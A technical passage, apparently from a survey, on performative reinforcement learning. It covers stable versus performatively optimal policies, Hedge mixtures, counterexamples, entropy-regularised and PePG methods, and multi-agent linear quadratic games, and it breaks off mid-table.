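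A ratifiable policy can be a poor one. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor rewards people for the choice it expects them to make. In one version, one action earns 10p and the other earns 5 + 10p, where p is the probability that the policy chooses the first action. The second action earns 5 more whatever p is, so a learner that converges will always play it and earn 5, even though always playing the first would earn 10. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites such failures as a reason to evaluate whole policies instead of learning action values.

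Some learners cannot converge even though a ratifiable policy exists. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller chooses between two cities and earns 10 times the probability that the policy chooses the other city. Only an even mix is ratifiable. An ε-greedy learner, which plays its current favourite except for occasional exploration, never mixes evenly and so never converges. This failure comes from the ε-greedy rule, since a policy gradient learner with small steps does converge on the same problem. If θ is the probability of choosing one city, that city's reward minus the other's is 10 − 20θ, which has the same form as in the tunnel example.

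Bell and colleagues' Repellor Problem is harder. It has three actions, and again only the even mix is ratifiable. Near that mix, raising an action's probability by 0.01 raises its reward by about 0.05, so learning moves the policy away from the mix. They proved that a class of learners, including softmax agents whose randomness fades slowly, almost surely never converges. They left policy gradient methods to future work, but the feedback near the even mix is the same as in the music example, so a policy gradient learner would also move away from it.

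Bell and colleagues also asked whether the share of time spent on each action converges when the policy does not. In one test, an ε-greedy learner played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the learner's policy, with a reward of 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. In five simulated runs, the learner switched between actions at longer and longer intervals. The researchers believe the shares never converge in this game, but have no proof.

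### Mixtures of policies

Even if a learner never settles on one policy, its history can be stable on average with a suitable learning rule. A mixture μ is a probability distribution over policies. The agent draws one policy from μ at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to that policy.

In the threshold example, the gradient learner's history approaches an equal mixture of θ = 0.45 and θ = 0.55. Action a then earns 0.7 in half the episodes and 0.3 in the other half, so it averages 0.5, the same as b. Any fixed policy would therefore average 0.5 in the environments this mixture produces. The mixture itself earns 0.49, so the best deviation gains only 0.01, and smaller steps would reduce this further. Retraining does worse because its history is half θ = 0 and half θ = 1, which earns 0.4, so a deviation gains 0.1 however long retraining continues.

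Drawing one of these policies per episode differs from deploying their average. The single policy θ = 1/2 also plays action a half the time, but action a then always earns 0.3.

For performative prediction, Farina and Perdomo proved that such mixtures can be found without any bound on sensitivity. They use no-regret algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight for any sequence of losses, including losses that react to the learner. If the learner draws uniformly from the models it has deployed, a fixed alternative could therefore gain at most the algorithm's total regret divided by the number of rounds.

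In one of their examples, a model predicts a number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if θ is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Retraining on only the latest outcome makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1. Retraining on all outcomes so far, starting from θ = 0, gives the predictions 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, ..., which approach 1/2. A fixed prediction of 1/2 is not stable, because the outcome would always be 1. But the history contains nearly equal numbers of zeros and ones, for which the best prediction is 1/2.

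A stable mixture can have a low return. In the threshold example, θ = 0.49 has a return of 0.598 in every episode, compared with about 0.5 for the nearly stable mixtures. The definition fits systems where people react to a randomly drawn model, as students may when it makes a prediction about them. It fits less well when users know how a service behaves on average, because they react to the mixture as a whole. Mandal, who extended mixtures to reinforcement learning, explicitly excludes that case.

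### Local and global stability

In reinforcement learning, a deviation also changes which states occur. As before, let V(π'; π) be the return of π' in the environment that π brings about. The global gap of a mixture is the most that one fixed policy π' could gain on average:

max over π' of E[ V(π'; π) − V(π; π) ],

where the average is over policies π drawn from μ. The mixture is globally stable if this gap is zero. A standard identity expresses the gain state by state:

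V(π'; π) − V(π; π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d'(s) Δ(s), with Δ(s) = Σₐ (π'(a|s) − π(a|s)) Q(s,a).

Here Q belongs to π in its own environment, and d'(s) is the discounted frequency with which π' would visit s there.

The local gap replaces d'(s) with d(s), the frequency for π. For a single policy, this measures how fast the return would initially rise if the policy moved towards π' while the environment stayed the same. A locally stable mixture therefore offers no first-order gain. If a single policy visits every state, a zero local gap also makes the global gap zero, because every action the policy takes is already optimal in its environment. With a mixture, the two gaps can differ because a deviation has to work across several environments.

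### Hedge and the natural policy gradient

Mandal's learners use Hedge, a no-regret rule that multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential of its latest payoff. The weighted version is

π_new(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp(η d(s) Q(s,a)),

and the unweighted version omits d(s). Both use the present environment's values, so both treat it as fixed.

The unweighted version is itself a policy gradient method. For softmax policies with a separate score for each state and action, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that the natural policy gradient update multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηA(s,a)/(1 − γ)) and then normalises. Replacing the advantage A with Q gives the same update, because V(s) cancels in the normalisation. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) uses the Q form. The weighted version takes smaller steps in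 states that the policy seldom visits. Mandal's theorems do not cover the ordinary softmax gradient, which also scales each step by π(a|s).

The proof of local stability treats each state as a separate game with payoffs d(s)Q(s,a). For each action, it takes the exponential of η times the action's total payoff so far, then tracks the sum of these exponentials. In each round, the logarithm of this sum grows by at most η times the learner's payoff, plus a small term proportional to η². After T rounds, the logarithm is at least η times the total payoff of the best action, minus ln A, where A is the number of actions. The learner's total therefore cannot be much lower than that of any fixed action. The argument does not depend on where the payoffs came from, so the environment may respond in any way.

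Adding up the S states and choosing η to suit T gives a bound for the uniform mixture of the T deployed policies:

local gap ≤ 1/(1 − γ)² · √(S ln A / 2T).

The bound shrinks at rate 1/√T even if the policies cycle forever. It applies to the whole history of policies but gives no guarantee for the last one, so an engineer would have to store the old policies and draw from them at random.

With 10 states, four actions and γ = 0.9, the return is at most 10. It takes about 69,000 deployments to lower the bound to 1 and 6.9 million to lower it to 0.1. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) note that a large platform might deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. For prediction with convex losses, they reduced the number of deployments to roughly d log(1/ε), where d is now the number of parameters and ε the permitted gap.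 Their result does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, where returns are generally not concave in the policy.

Mandal also proves a version for learners that estimate d and Q from trajectories. This version requires the learner to start trajectories from state–action pairs of its choice. A simulator allows this, but a recommender system cannot put a user in a chosen state.

### The survival chain

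Mandal shows that a locally stable policy can still leave large gains available, using an example that the AI model Fable 5 generated. An agent passes through a series of rooms, each with a left and a right door. In one version of the building, left doors are safe and each right door ends the run with some probability, say 1/2. The other version swaps the doors. An agent that gets through every room earns 1 per step from then on, and all other rewards are zero. The environment is always the version in which the deployed policy is less likely to survive.

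One example has two rooms and a mixture of two policies, each used in half of the episodes. The first policy goes left with probability 0.51 in every room, and the second with probability 0.49. The environment makes the right doors safe for the first policy and the left doors safe for the second. Averaged over episodes, both doors in a room are equally good, so changing the policy in one room gains almost nothing. To first order, the best deviation adds 0.0075 to the probability of survival. Moving both policies closer to 1/2 brings this gain as near to zero as desired. Mandal calls local stability exactly achievable here, but the proof establishes only that the gain can approach zero. At exactly 1/2, the tie-breaking rule always makes the left doors safe, so going left improves the probability of survival.

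A policy that always goes left survives for certain in one version and with probability 1/4 in the other, for an average of 0.625, compared with 0.555 for the mixture. A change in one room is right half the time. When the agent makes the same change in both rooms, the two choices are right or wrong together, which raises the chance of getting through both. A first-order calculation misses this interaction because it adds the effects of the rooms separately.

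No other mixture avoids the problem. In either version, the survival probabilities of "always left" and "always right" add up to 1.25, so against any mixture at least one of them averages 0.625 or more. A deployed policy faces whichever version is worse for it and survives with probability at most (3/4)², or 0.5625. The better fixed policy's average survival probability is therefore at least 0.0625 higher than any deployed policy's. With ten rooms, the better fixed policy survives at least half of the time on average, and no deployed policy survives more than about 5.6% of the time.

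The result for prediction avoids this because it assumes convex losses, under which the average of two models does at least as well as a random choice between them. Farina and Perdomo prove that without convexity, even approximately stable mixtures may not exist. In the chain, a coin toss between "always left" and "always right" does better than any one policy the agent could deploy, but the agent cannot use the coin toss because the environment responds after the toss.

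### Global stability when transitions change little

If only the rewards respond to the policy, the visit frequencies d'(s) of a deviation are the same in every environment. The guarantees for separate states then add up with fixed weights, and Hedge reaches global stability. Mandal extends this argument to transition laws that stay close to a reference law. For every policy, state and action, the absolute differences between the two laws' next-state probabilities must sum to at most ε_P. The transition law may therefore jump at a threshold if the jump is small, and the rewards may change in any way.

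Under this condition, unweighted Hedge satisfies

global gap ≤ 1/(1 − γ)² · √(ln A / 2T) + γε_P/(1 − γ)³.

The first term shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. The second is a floor that remains because changing the transition law by ε_P can shift the visit frequencies of a deviation by γε_P/(1 − γ) in total. At γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.001, the floor is 0.9 out of a maximum return of 10. Once ε_P exceeds about 0.011, the bound exceeds the maximum return and guarantees nothing. At γ = 0.99, this happens at an ε_P of about 0.0001.

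Mandal does not prove that the weighted rule achieves this bound or that the unweighted rule achieves local stability in general, and leaves open whether one algorithm can do both.

### Whether the floor is unavoidable

Mandal calls the floor unavoidable on the strength of a lower bound. An agent chooses once among K actions, and success earns 1 per step from then on. Every action succeeds with probability 1/2 except a hidden one, which succeeds with probability 1/2 + ε_P/2 if the policy plays it less than half of the time and 1/2 − ε_P/2 otherwise. For K of at least 20, any algorithm that uses at most K/(24ε_P²) trajectories has an expected global gap of at least

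γε_P / (8(1 − γ))

for some choice of the hidden action. With so little data, the learner cannot tell which action is hidden. It will usually play that action too little, so a deviation to it would gain.

The lower bound applies only up to a limited number of trajectories, about 833,000 with 20 actions and ε_P = 0.001. A learner with enough data to identify the hidden action can bring the gap arbitrarily close to zero by mixing policies that play that action slightly less and slightly more than half of the time, as in the threshold example. Mandal's first theorem leads to the same conclusion. The agent makes only one decision that matters, so the local and global gaps are equal, and weighted Hedge drives both to zero.

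The survival chain does give a permanent lower bound on the gap, but a much smaller one. If each wrong door ends the run with probability ε_P, the gap for two rooms is at least γ²ε_P²/(4(1 − γ)) for every mixture. This lower bound is proportional to ε_P², while the upper bound is proportional to ε_P.

A small change to the chain removes that difference. The modified chain keeps one risky room and lets the agent stay in the last room for good, where the right door gives a reward of 1 per step and the wrong door gives 0. The building's version determines both which door is safe and which door is rewarded. As a fraction of the maximum return, γ/(1 − γ), "always left" gets 1 in one version and 0 in the other, and "always right" gets the reverse, so at least one of them averages 1/2 or more against any mixture of the two versions.

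Let x and y be a deployed policy's chances of passing the risky room in the two versions, which add up to 2 − ε_P, and let q be its probability of going left in the last room. The policy earns xq in one version and y(1 − q) in the other. The smaller of these is at most xy/(x + y), which is at most (x + y)/4 = 1/2 − ε_P/4. Every mixture therefore has a global gap of at least γε_P/(4(1 − γ)), however much data the learner has. A gap at least proportional to ε_P is thus unavoidable, although the hidden-action theorem does not prove this.

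Adding more risky rooms raises this floor. For γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.001, the bounds compare as follows:

| Result | Where it applies | Global gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted Hedge | Its history, after many rounds | At most 0.9 |
| Hidden action | Up to 833,000 trajectories, with 20 actions | At least 0.0011 |
| Survival chain, two rooms | Every mixture, with any amount of data | At least 0.000002 |
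| Modified chain, one risky room | Every mixture, with any amount of data | At least 0.0023 |
| Modified chain, nine risky rooms | Every mixture, with any amount of data | At least 0.0087 |

The upper bound is still about 100 times the largest of these floors. If we choose the number of risky rooms to suit γ, the floor grows like ε_P/(1 − γ)², which is one factor of 1/(1 − γ) less than the upper bound.

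## Proofs for methods that follow the full gradient

Retraining and Hedge treat the present environment as fixed at each update, so they can guarantee at most a stable policy, which can be very poor. Suppose there is one state with two actions, and both earn f(θ), where θ is the probability of playing the first. The actions are equally good in every environment, so every policy is performatively stable, including the worst. To find a better θ, a learner has to compare the environments that different values of θ produce.

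The full gradient in this example is f′(θ), and following it increases f. But f can be any smooth function, so it may have many local maxima, and the learner may stop at one that is not the global maximum. A proof of convergence to the performatively optimal policy therefore requires a way to estimate the full gradient and a condition that rules out such maxima.

### An entropy bonus that removes false peaks

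Chen and Huang obtain such a condition by adding −λ log π(a|s) to every reward. The addition is larger for actions that the policy seldom plays. Averaged over actions it equals λ times the entropy of the policy in that state, which ranges from 0 for a deterministic choice to ln A for a uniform one. Let V(π) be the expected discounted sum of rewards and bonuses once the environment has responded to π. For any two policies π₀ and π₁, they prove that

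V(π₁) ≤ V(π₀) + G(π₀)/D − (μ/2)‖π₁ − π₀‖².

G(π₀) is the largest first-order gain from moving towards any other policy, computed with the full gradient. D is a lower bound on the discounted frequency of visits to every state, under any policy and transition law. If G(π₀) is zero and μ is not negative, no policy has a higher V than π₀. This is a form of gradient dominance, the property that ruled out bad resting points for the linear regulator.

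The sign of μ depends on a contest between the bonus and the environment's response:

μ = Dλ/(1 − γ) − 6γS(1 + λ ln A)·c_p / (D(1 − γ)³) − c_r / (D²(1 − γ)²),

c_p = ε_p(√A + γε_p√S) + (1 − γ)σ_p,

c_r = (1 − γ)σ_r + 4ε_r(√A + ε_p√S).

Here ε_p and ε_r measure how sensitive the transition law and the rewards are to the policy, and σ_p and σ_r bound how fast the derivatives of those responses change. All four are zero in a fixed environment.

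The proof mixes the occupancy measures of two policies. In a fixed environment, the mixture is the occupancy measure of a third policy, whose reward is the average of the two policies' rewards and whose bonus is greater than the average of their bonuses. This surplus gives the first term of μ. If the transition law depends on the policy, the third policy no longer produces the mixed occupancy measure, and the second term bounds the resulting error. The third term bounds the error that arises when the rewards depend on the policy. The published derivation of the second term has a gap, because it differentiates P(s'|s,a) only with respect to π(a|s), although the transition law may depend on the whole policy. The correct term may be larger, but it would still go to zero as the transition law becomes less sensitive to the policy.

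For 10 states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and a uniform starting state, D is 0.01, because under some transition law the agent might never return to a given state. If only the rewards respond to the policy, linearly and with a sensitivity of 0.001, μ is nonnegative once λ reaches 80,000. The bonus is then far larger than the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. If the transition law responds too, λ also multiplies part of the second term, and no λ is large enough unless ε_p is below about 7 × 10⁻⁹. These conditions are sufficient, but a problem that violates them may still have no false peaks.

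### The best regularised policy can be the worst policy

The guarantee concerns rewards plus bonuses, and the difference matters. In the music example, where listeners come to like whatever they hear, the return per step was 1/2 + k(θ − 1/2)², with its lowest value at θ = 1/2. For k = 1, adding λ times the entropy makes this function concave exactly when λ is at least 1/2. The single remaining peak is then at θ = 1/2, so a method that provably finds the regularised optimum ends at the policy with the lowest actual return, 0.5 instead of 0.75. Repeated retraining with the same bonus converges to the same policy. (The formula for μ asks for more still, a λ of at least 28 at γ = 0.9.)

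More generally, the bonus can add at most λ ln A/(1 − γ) to V, so the regularised optimum may fall short of the best actual return by up to that amount. Chen and Huang's simulation uses λ = 0.5, four actions and γ = 0.95, so the loss could be as large as 13.9 out of a maximum return of 20, though it may be much smaller.

When μ is negative, their theorem still limits the shortfall in V to at most |μ|S for a policy with no first-order gain. This bound tends to zero if the sensitivities and λ tend to zero, but it is 80,000 with the figures above and λ = 0.

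### Steep gradients near deterministic policies

The entropy bonus prevents the usual smoothness condition from holding over the whole set of policies. With two actions, the derivative of λ times the entropy is λ ln((1 − θ)/θ). It is 4.6λ at θ = 0.01 and 13.8λ at θ = 10⁻⁶, and it grows without limit as θ approaches zero.

Near the edge, however, the steep gradient always points away from it. Chen and Huang prove that if a policy gives some action a very small probability, swapping the probabilities of the most and least likely actions in each state would give a large first-order gain. A policy with no first-order gain must therefore give every action a probability of at least some π_min > 0. The search can stay among policies that give every action a probability of at least Δ = π_min/3, where the gradient is bounded and changes at a limited rate.

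The result then extends from this smaller set to all policies. At a nearly stationary policy in the set, every probability is at least 2Δ. The midpoint between that policy and any other is therefore also in the set, so the first-order gain outside the set is at most twice the gain inside it.

The guaranteed floor can be extremely low. For a fixed environment, their argument gives π_min = exp(−C/λ)/A, where C = 1 + γ(1 + λ ln A)/(1 − γ). This is less than A^(−1/(1 − γ)), however large λ is. With four actions, this bound is about one in a million at γ = 0.9 and less than 10⁻⁶⁰ at γ = 0.99. The prescribed step size is proportional to π_min. Their simulation uses a floor of 0.001 instead.

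### Measuring the response by deploying perturbed policies

Chen and Huang estimate the full gradient with a zeroth-order method, meaning one that uses only measured values of V. At each iteration, the learner draws N random directions u. Each direction adds to some action probabilities and subtracts from others, so that the total in every state stays the same. The learner deploys π + δu, estimates its return in the environment it brings about, and does the same for π − δu. The gradient estimate is

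S(A − 1)/(2Nδ) · Σ (V̂₊ − V̂₋) u,

where V̂₊ and V̂₋ are the two measured values for each direction.

The one-state example from Mandal and colleagues, without the bonus, shows why this works. The return per step is 1/2 + εθ − 2εθ². With ε = 0.2, deploying θ = 0.12 and θ = 0.08 gives returns of 0.51824 and 0.51344. Dividing the difference by 0.04 gives a slope of 0.12, which is the full gradient at θ = 0.1. The fixed-environment gradient there is −0.04, so following it would move the policy the wrong way. The perturbed deployments give the right direction because each return is measured after the rewards have changed in response to the deployed policy.

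Errors in the measured returns shift the slope more when the perturbation is small. In this example, an error of 0.003 in each return could shift the slope by 0.15, enough to reverse its sign. The theorem therefore sets δ proportional to the target accuracy and the permitted measurement error proportional to the square of that accuracy.

The learner then takes a Frank–Wolfe step. In each state it picks the action with the largest entry in the estimated gradient, forms a target policy that gives every other action probability Δ, and moves a fraction β of the way towards that target. With four actions, β = 0.01 and Δ = 0.001, a first step from the uniform policy raises the chosen action's probability from 0.25 to 0.2575 and lowers the others to 0.2475. The gradient affects only which action the learner picks, so a steep gradient cannot cause a large jump. Each new policy also stays in the permitted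 set automatically.

The method needs a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε² to come within a distance ε of the best V, and about as many directions at each iteration. The number of policy evaluations therefore grows as 1/ε⁴, apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving ε takes 16 times as many evaluations. Each evaluation must also be four times as accurate, which takes 16 times as many trajectories if the learner averages returns, so the total number of trajectories rises 256-fold. Chen and Huang describe the complexity as polynomial. It is polynomial in 1/ε, but the hidden constants include 1/π_min, which their argument bounds only by an exponential in 1/(1 − γ).

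### PePG and its model of the response

The Performative Policy Gradient algorithm (PePG) of Basu and colleagues instead calculates the response from a model. In each round, the learner runs the current policy to collect a batch of trajectories. For each step, it subtracts a neural network's estimate of V(s) from the return from that step onward, multiplies the difference by ∇ log π + ∇ log P_θ, and adds ∇r_θ. It discounts these terms, sums them over each trajectory, and averages the sums over the batch. It then adds η times this average to θ and refits the network to the recorded returns.

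The trajectories contain the states, actions and returns, but not ∇ log P_θ or ∇r_θ. The user must provide formulas for both, so PePG needs a differentiable model of how the environment responds to the policy. The main convergence theorem uses the exponential model introduced earlier, with P_θ(s'|s,a) proportional to exp(θ(s,a)ψ(s')) and ψ known. The policy is a softmax of the same scores θ(s,a), and the reward is ξθ(s,a) clipped to [−Rmax, Rmax], with ξ a known constant.

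In this model the environment responds to the scores themselves, not only to the policy. Raising every score in a state by the same amount leaves a softmax policy unchanged but increases the reward of every action. A learner can therefore earn Rmax at every step by raising all scores above Rmax/ξ, whatever its policy. Users who react to the recommendations they receive would not behave like this, because they cannot react to a change in scores that leaves the recommendations the same.

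### Separating a change of policy from a change of environment

The convergence proof starts from a version of the performance difference lemma, the identity behind the local and global gaps. Let π be the new policy and π' the old one. Basu and colleagues first compare the two policies in the old environment, and then compare the two environments under the new policy. The total difference in return is

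1/(1 − γ) · E[ A(s,a) + r_π(s,a) − r_π'(s,a) + γ Σ (P_π(s'|s,a) − P_π'(s'|s,a)) V_π(s') ],

where the sum runs over s'. The average uses the occupancy measure of the new policy in the old environment. A is the advantage under the old policy in that environment, and V_π(s') is the return of the new policy in the new environment.

In the one-state example with ε = 0.2, the stable policy θ = 0 earns 0.5 per step and the performatively optimal policy θ = 1/4 earns 0.525. At the stable policy both actions earn 0.5, so the advantage term is zero and a method that uses only advantages finds no improvement. Switching to the optimal policy lowers the reward for action a by 0.05 and raises the reward for action b by 0.05. The optimal policy plays these actions with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, so the average reward rises by 0.025, which is the whole difference between the two policies.

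Basu and colleagues bound the response terms and conclude that stability-seeking algorithms lose return of order 1/(1 − γ). But an upper bound on those terms does not show that any algorithm loses that much.

### The three-step proof and its leftover error

The proof first shows that J is smooth in θ, with a constant L that bounds how fast the full gradient changes. As with the linear regulator, exact gradient steps of size 1/L then each improve J. Retraining lacks this guarantee, which holds here because J already includes the environment's response.

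Next comes a gradient dominance inequality with an extra term:

J(best) − J(θ) ≤ √(SA) · Cov · ‖∇J(θ)‖ + leftover.

Cov is the largest ratio between the optimal policy's occupancy of a state–action pair and the learner's, where both act in the environment that the learner's policy produces. Finally, the return cannot rise without limit, so the gradient must become small at some step. The inequality then bounds the shortfall of the policy at that step by a chosen ε plus the leftover term.

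The published proof of the inequality makes a mistake with signs. It bounds the average advantage under the optimal policy's occupancy measure by Cov times the average under the learner's own. The second average is always zero, so the bound would mean that no policy could ever improve in its present environment. Suppose that two actions earn 1 and 0 and the learner plays each half the time. Their advantages are 1/2 and −1/2, which average to zero, but always playing the better action gains 1/2. Counting only the positive advantages repairs this step, and the result for general environments then keeps its form. Its leftover is

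(1 + Cov)(L_r + L_P · Rmax) / (1 − γ)²,

where L_r and L_P are the sensitivities of the rewards and transition law.

With γ = 0.9, Rmax = 1 and both sensitivities at 0.001, the leftover is 0.4 when Cov has its minimum value of 1. Returns range from −10 to 10, so that would be a strong guarantee. But if the learner plays the optimal action only 1% of the time in some state, Cov can be around 100, and the leftover reaches the full range of 20. Cov is also a maximum over all parameters, and a softmax policy can make any probability arbitrarily small. The theorem therefore needs something to keep the probabilities of optimal actions from becoming too small, as the probability floor does in Chen and Huang's method.

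### What "converges to optimal" means

For the model with scores, Basu and colleagues give a shorter leftover error term without Cov, γRmaxψmax/(1 − γ)², where ψmax is the largest value of ψ. They then set ψmax to the order of (1 − γ)/γ, which makes the term about Rmax/(1 − γ). Rewards lie between −Rmax and Rmax, so possible returns span 2Rmax/(1 − γ), and the permitted error is about half that range. With Rmax = 1 and γ = 0.9, a policy with a return of 0 would satisfy the bound when the best return is 10. If the best return were 0 or less, every policy would satisfy it.

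Choosing ψmax this way also restricts the environment. At γ = 0.9, ψmax is 0.11, so raising a score by 1 changes the relative odds of two next states by at most 12%. With ψmax = 1, the leftover would be 90, more than four times the range. The formula in the December 2025 version of the paper gives a larger leftover, which is 30 even at ψmax = 0.11.

The shorter bound also fails in a simple case. If every score is below −Rmax/ξ, every action earns −Rmax in every state. Small changes in the scores alter neither the rewards nor the return, so the full gradient is zero and the learner stays at the worst possible return. The shortfall is 2Rmax/(1 − γ), twice what the bound allows. The proof does not cover this case because it uses ξ as the derivative of the reward even beyond the cut-off. A learner that starts with scores near zero avoids this problem, but the theorem does not assume such a start.

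In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Basu and colleagues nevertheless state that PePG converges to performatively optimal policies, which they describe as "policies that remain optimal under the distribution shifts induced by themselves". That description fits performatively stable policies better, though the body of the paper defines both terms correctly. More accurately, the general result is that, with exact gradients, at least one policy reached during training comes within a fixed distance of the optimum, and this distance depends on how strongly the environment responds.

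That distance shrinks to zero as the sensitivities do, provided that Cov stays bounded. In a fixed environment the distance is zero, but the full gradient is then the ordinary one and PePG is unnecessary. Basu and colleagues also expect the distance to vanish if the environment's response fades over time. They suggest that some error may be inherent to performative reinforcement learning, but it cannot be inherent to every such problem. In the one-state example the return is concave in θ, so small steps along the full gradient reach θ = 1/4 exactly, and Chen and Huang's theorem leaves no error when μ is nonnegative.

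### Deployments, slow responses and wrong models

In the simulation by Chen and Huang, a policy has 15 free probabilities. Their method runs for 401 iterations and tests 1,000 directions in each, with two perturbed deployments per direction, for a total of 802,000 deployments. This would take more than 10,000 years at the few dozen deployments a year that Farina and Perdomo consider realistic for a large platform. With exact measurements, varying the 15 probabilities one at a time would take only 30 deployments per iteration. A platform could also test several policies at once on separate groups of users, provided that each group responds only to its own policy.

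PePG deploys one policy per update, and its main test uses 1,000 updates. With 10 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, Rmax = 1 and Cov = 1, the theoretical formula gives about 1.3 million updates for ε = 1. This count assumes exact gradients and a hidden constant of 1 in L.

| | Zeroth-order Frank–Wolfe | PePG | Repeated retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Highest regularised return after the response | Highest return after the response | A policy that is optimal in its own environment |
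| Information needed for an update | Measured returns of perturbed policies | Trajectories and derivatives of the response | Trajectories from the current policy |
| Deployments per update | 2N | 1 | 1 |
| Main risk with a slow response | The measurements miss part of it | The data lag behind the model | The data describe an unsettled environment |
| Effect of a wrong response model | None, as it uses no model | The gradient can point the wrong way | None, as it uses no model |

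In the navigation app example, an error in the model changes where the learner settles. The average value of a trip is 1 + 2θ − 4θ², where θ is the share of drivers sent through the tunnel. The fixed-environment gradient is 2 − 4θ, and the effect of traffic on the tunnel's value adds −4θ. If a model multiplies this second term by c, the learner settles where 2 − 4θ − 4cθ = 0, at θ = 1/(2(1 + c)). The correct value, c = 1, gives θ = 1/4 and an average trip value of 1.25.

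Moderate errors in the size of the response do little harm here. A model that halves or doubles the response leads to a value of 1.22, well above the 1 that the stable policy achieves. An error in the sign is more serious. With c = −1/2, traffic makes the tunnel faster in the model, so the learner sends everyone into it. Each trip is then worth −1, which is much worse than if the learner had ignored the response altogether.

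Perturbed deployments avoid this error, but they can reproduce the milder one if the learner measures too early. Suppose traffic has settled before each test and then closes 10% of the remaining gap to the new policy each round. A learner that measures after one round captures only 10% of the response, which has the same effect as c = 0.1, so it settles at θ = 0.45 with a value of 1.08. It has to wait 22 rounds to capture 90% of the response, which raises the value to almost 1.25. If it measures before traffic reacts, it estimates the fixed-environment gradient and moves toward the stable policy despite the extra deployments.

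A slow response affects PePG differently, because its model may correctly describe the settled environment while its trajectories come from one that is still changing. The convergence theorem assumes the environment has fully responded before each batch, and Basu and colleagues' experiments also use an immediate response.

### The case for aiming at stability

Supporters of stability can reply that their target requires much less information. Mandal and colleagues optimise in the environment that the last deployment produced, so the update needs no model of the response and no test deployments of perturbed policies. Mandal and Radanović need only trajectories from the current policy, provided these cover the relevant states and actions well enough. The convergence proofs do assume a bound on sensitivity, but this is a weaker requirement than knowing the derivative of every transition probability.

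Stability is also easier to check than performative optimality. With enough data from one environment, an engineer can test whether any other policy would do better there. To check performative optimality, the engineer must know how every alternative policy would perform in the environment it would produce, which doesn't exist yet. The theorems above replace that knowledge with assumptions about smoothness and sensitivity, which the engineer would have to justify separately.

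A stable policy can still be poor, as the example with f(θ) showed, but a performatively optimal policy is harder to keep. If one team reaches the optimum with the full gradient and another then uses ordinary retraining, the policy can move away from the optimum, as it does in the one-state example. To preserve the optimum, every later training run also has to account for how the dynamics respond to the policy.

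## Proofs and counterexamples for several learners

An environment can also respond to a policy because it contains other learners. When two programs bid in the same auctions, each program's rewards depend on how the other bids, and both change their bids as they learn. Each can estimate its gradient correctly for the other's current policy, but after both update, each faces a different environment.

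### Two learners that circle

Suppose that one learner adjusts a number x to maximise xy, while another adjusts y to maximise −xy. Their gradients are y and −x. At x = y = 0, neither can gain by changing its own number alone, which makes this point a Nash equilibrium. With vanishingly small steps, x² + y² changes at the rate 2xy − 2yx = 0, so the pair moves around a circle. With steps of size η, the updates are

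x_new = x + ηy and y_new = y − ηx.

After one step, the squared distance from the equilibrium is (1 + η²)(x² + y²), so every step multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²), as in the news and music example.

The order of the updates also matters. If the second learner uses x_new to update y, the pair stays on a fixed ellipse for any η below 2, so the learners no longer spiral but still never reach the equilibrium.

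Penalties can make them converge. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, study zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player receives a bonus of weight α for randomness and pays a penalty of weight β for changing its policy. They prove that the updates converge from nearby if

α(α + 2β) > ‖R‖²/4,

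where ‖R‖ is the spectral norm of the payoff matrix. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, and the right-hand side is 1. A short calculation shows why the condition is exact there. Near the even mix, each round multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + β²)/(α + β). Without the bonus this is √(1 + 1/β²), the same factor as before with η = 1/β. At β = 1 the factor is 0.94 for α = 0.5 and 1.09 for α = 0.3, and in the simulations of Ota and colleagues the policies converged in the first case and cycled in the second. The bonus is harmless in matching pennies because the equilibrium is already as random as possible. In most games it shifts the resting point away from the equilibrium.

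### Linear quadratic games

The circling example has no states. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, asked whether learners also fail to converge in the multi-player version of the linear quadratic regulator. Several players push the same state z:

z' = Az + B₁u₁ + … + B_N u_N, with u_i = −K_i z.

Player i has a loss of zᵀQ_i z + u_iᵀR_i u_i at every step, where Q_i and R_i are positive definite, and adjusts only K_i. In a two-player game, if player 2 holds K₂ fixed, player 1 has an ordinary regulator problem with A − B₂K₂ in place of A. Player 2's learning therefore changes player 1's transition law.

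All players take gradient steps at the same time. The gradient for player i is

2(R_i K_i − B_iᵀP_i Ā)Σ,

where Ā is the closed loop under all the policies, P_i is the matrix that gives player i's future cost from each state, and Σ sums zzᵀ along the trajectory. If every player's gradient is zero, every player has solved its own regulator, because Fazel and colleagues proved that a regulator has no other stationary points when the starting states vary in every direction. The joint policy is then a Nash equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues conclude that simultaneous learning in these games has no false resting points. It can still fail to reach the true ones.

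### How an equilibrium can repel learners

The players' gradients, stacked into one vector ω, have a Jacobian Dω that records how each gradient changes with each parameter. Near an equilibrium, a step of size η multiplies a small deviation by I − ηDω, so a deviation along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by 1 − ηλ. Small enough steps shrink this deviation if the real part of λ is positive, but it grows at every step size if the real part is negative.

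With a single learner, Dω is the matrix of second derivatives of one cost function, and it has no negative eigenvalues at a minimum. With several learners, each player's own second derivatives are positive at an equilibrium, but the players' effects on one another can outweigh them.

A game with two controllers and one state variable shows this without any numerical search. Let z' = 1.2z + u₁ + u₂ with u_i = −k_i z, let each controller pay 0.01z² + u_i² per step, and start at z = 1. Each step multiplies the state by c = 1.2 − k₁ − k₂, and controller i pays (0.01 + k_i²)/(1 − c²) in total. The game has three equilibria:

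| k₁ | k₂ | Cost to controller 1 | Cost to controller 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
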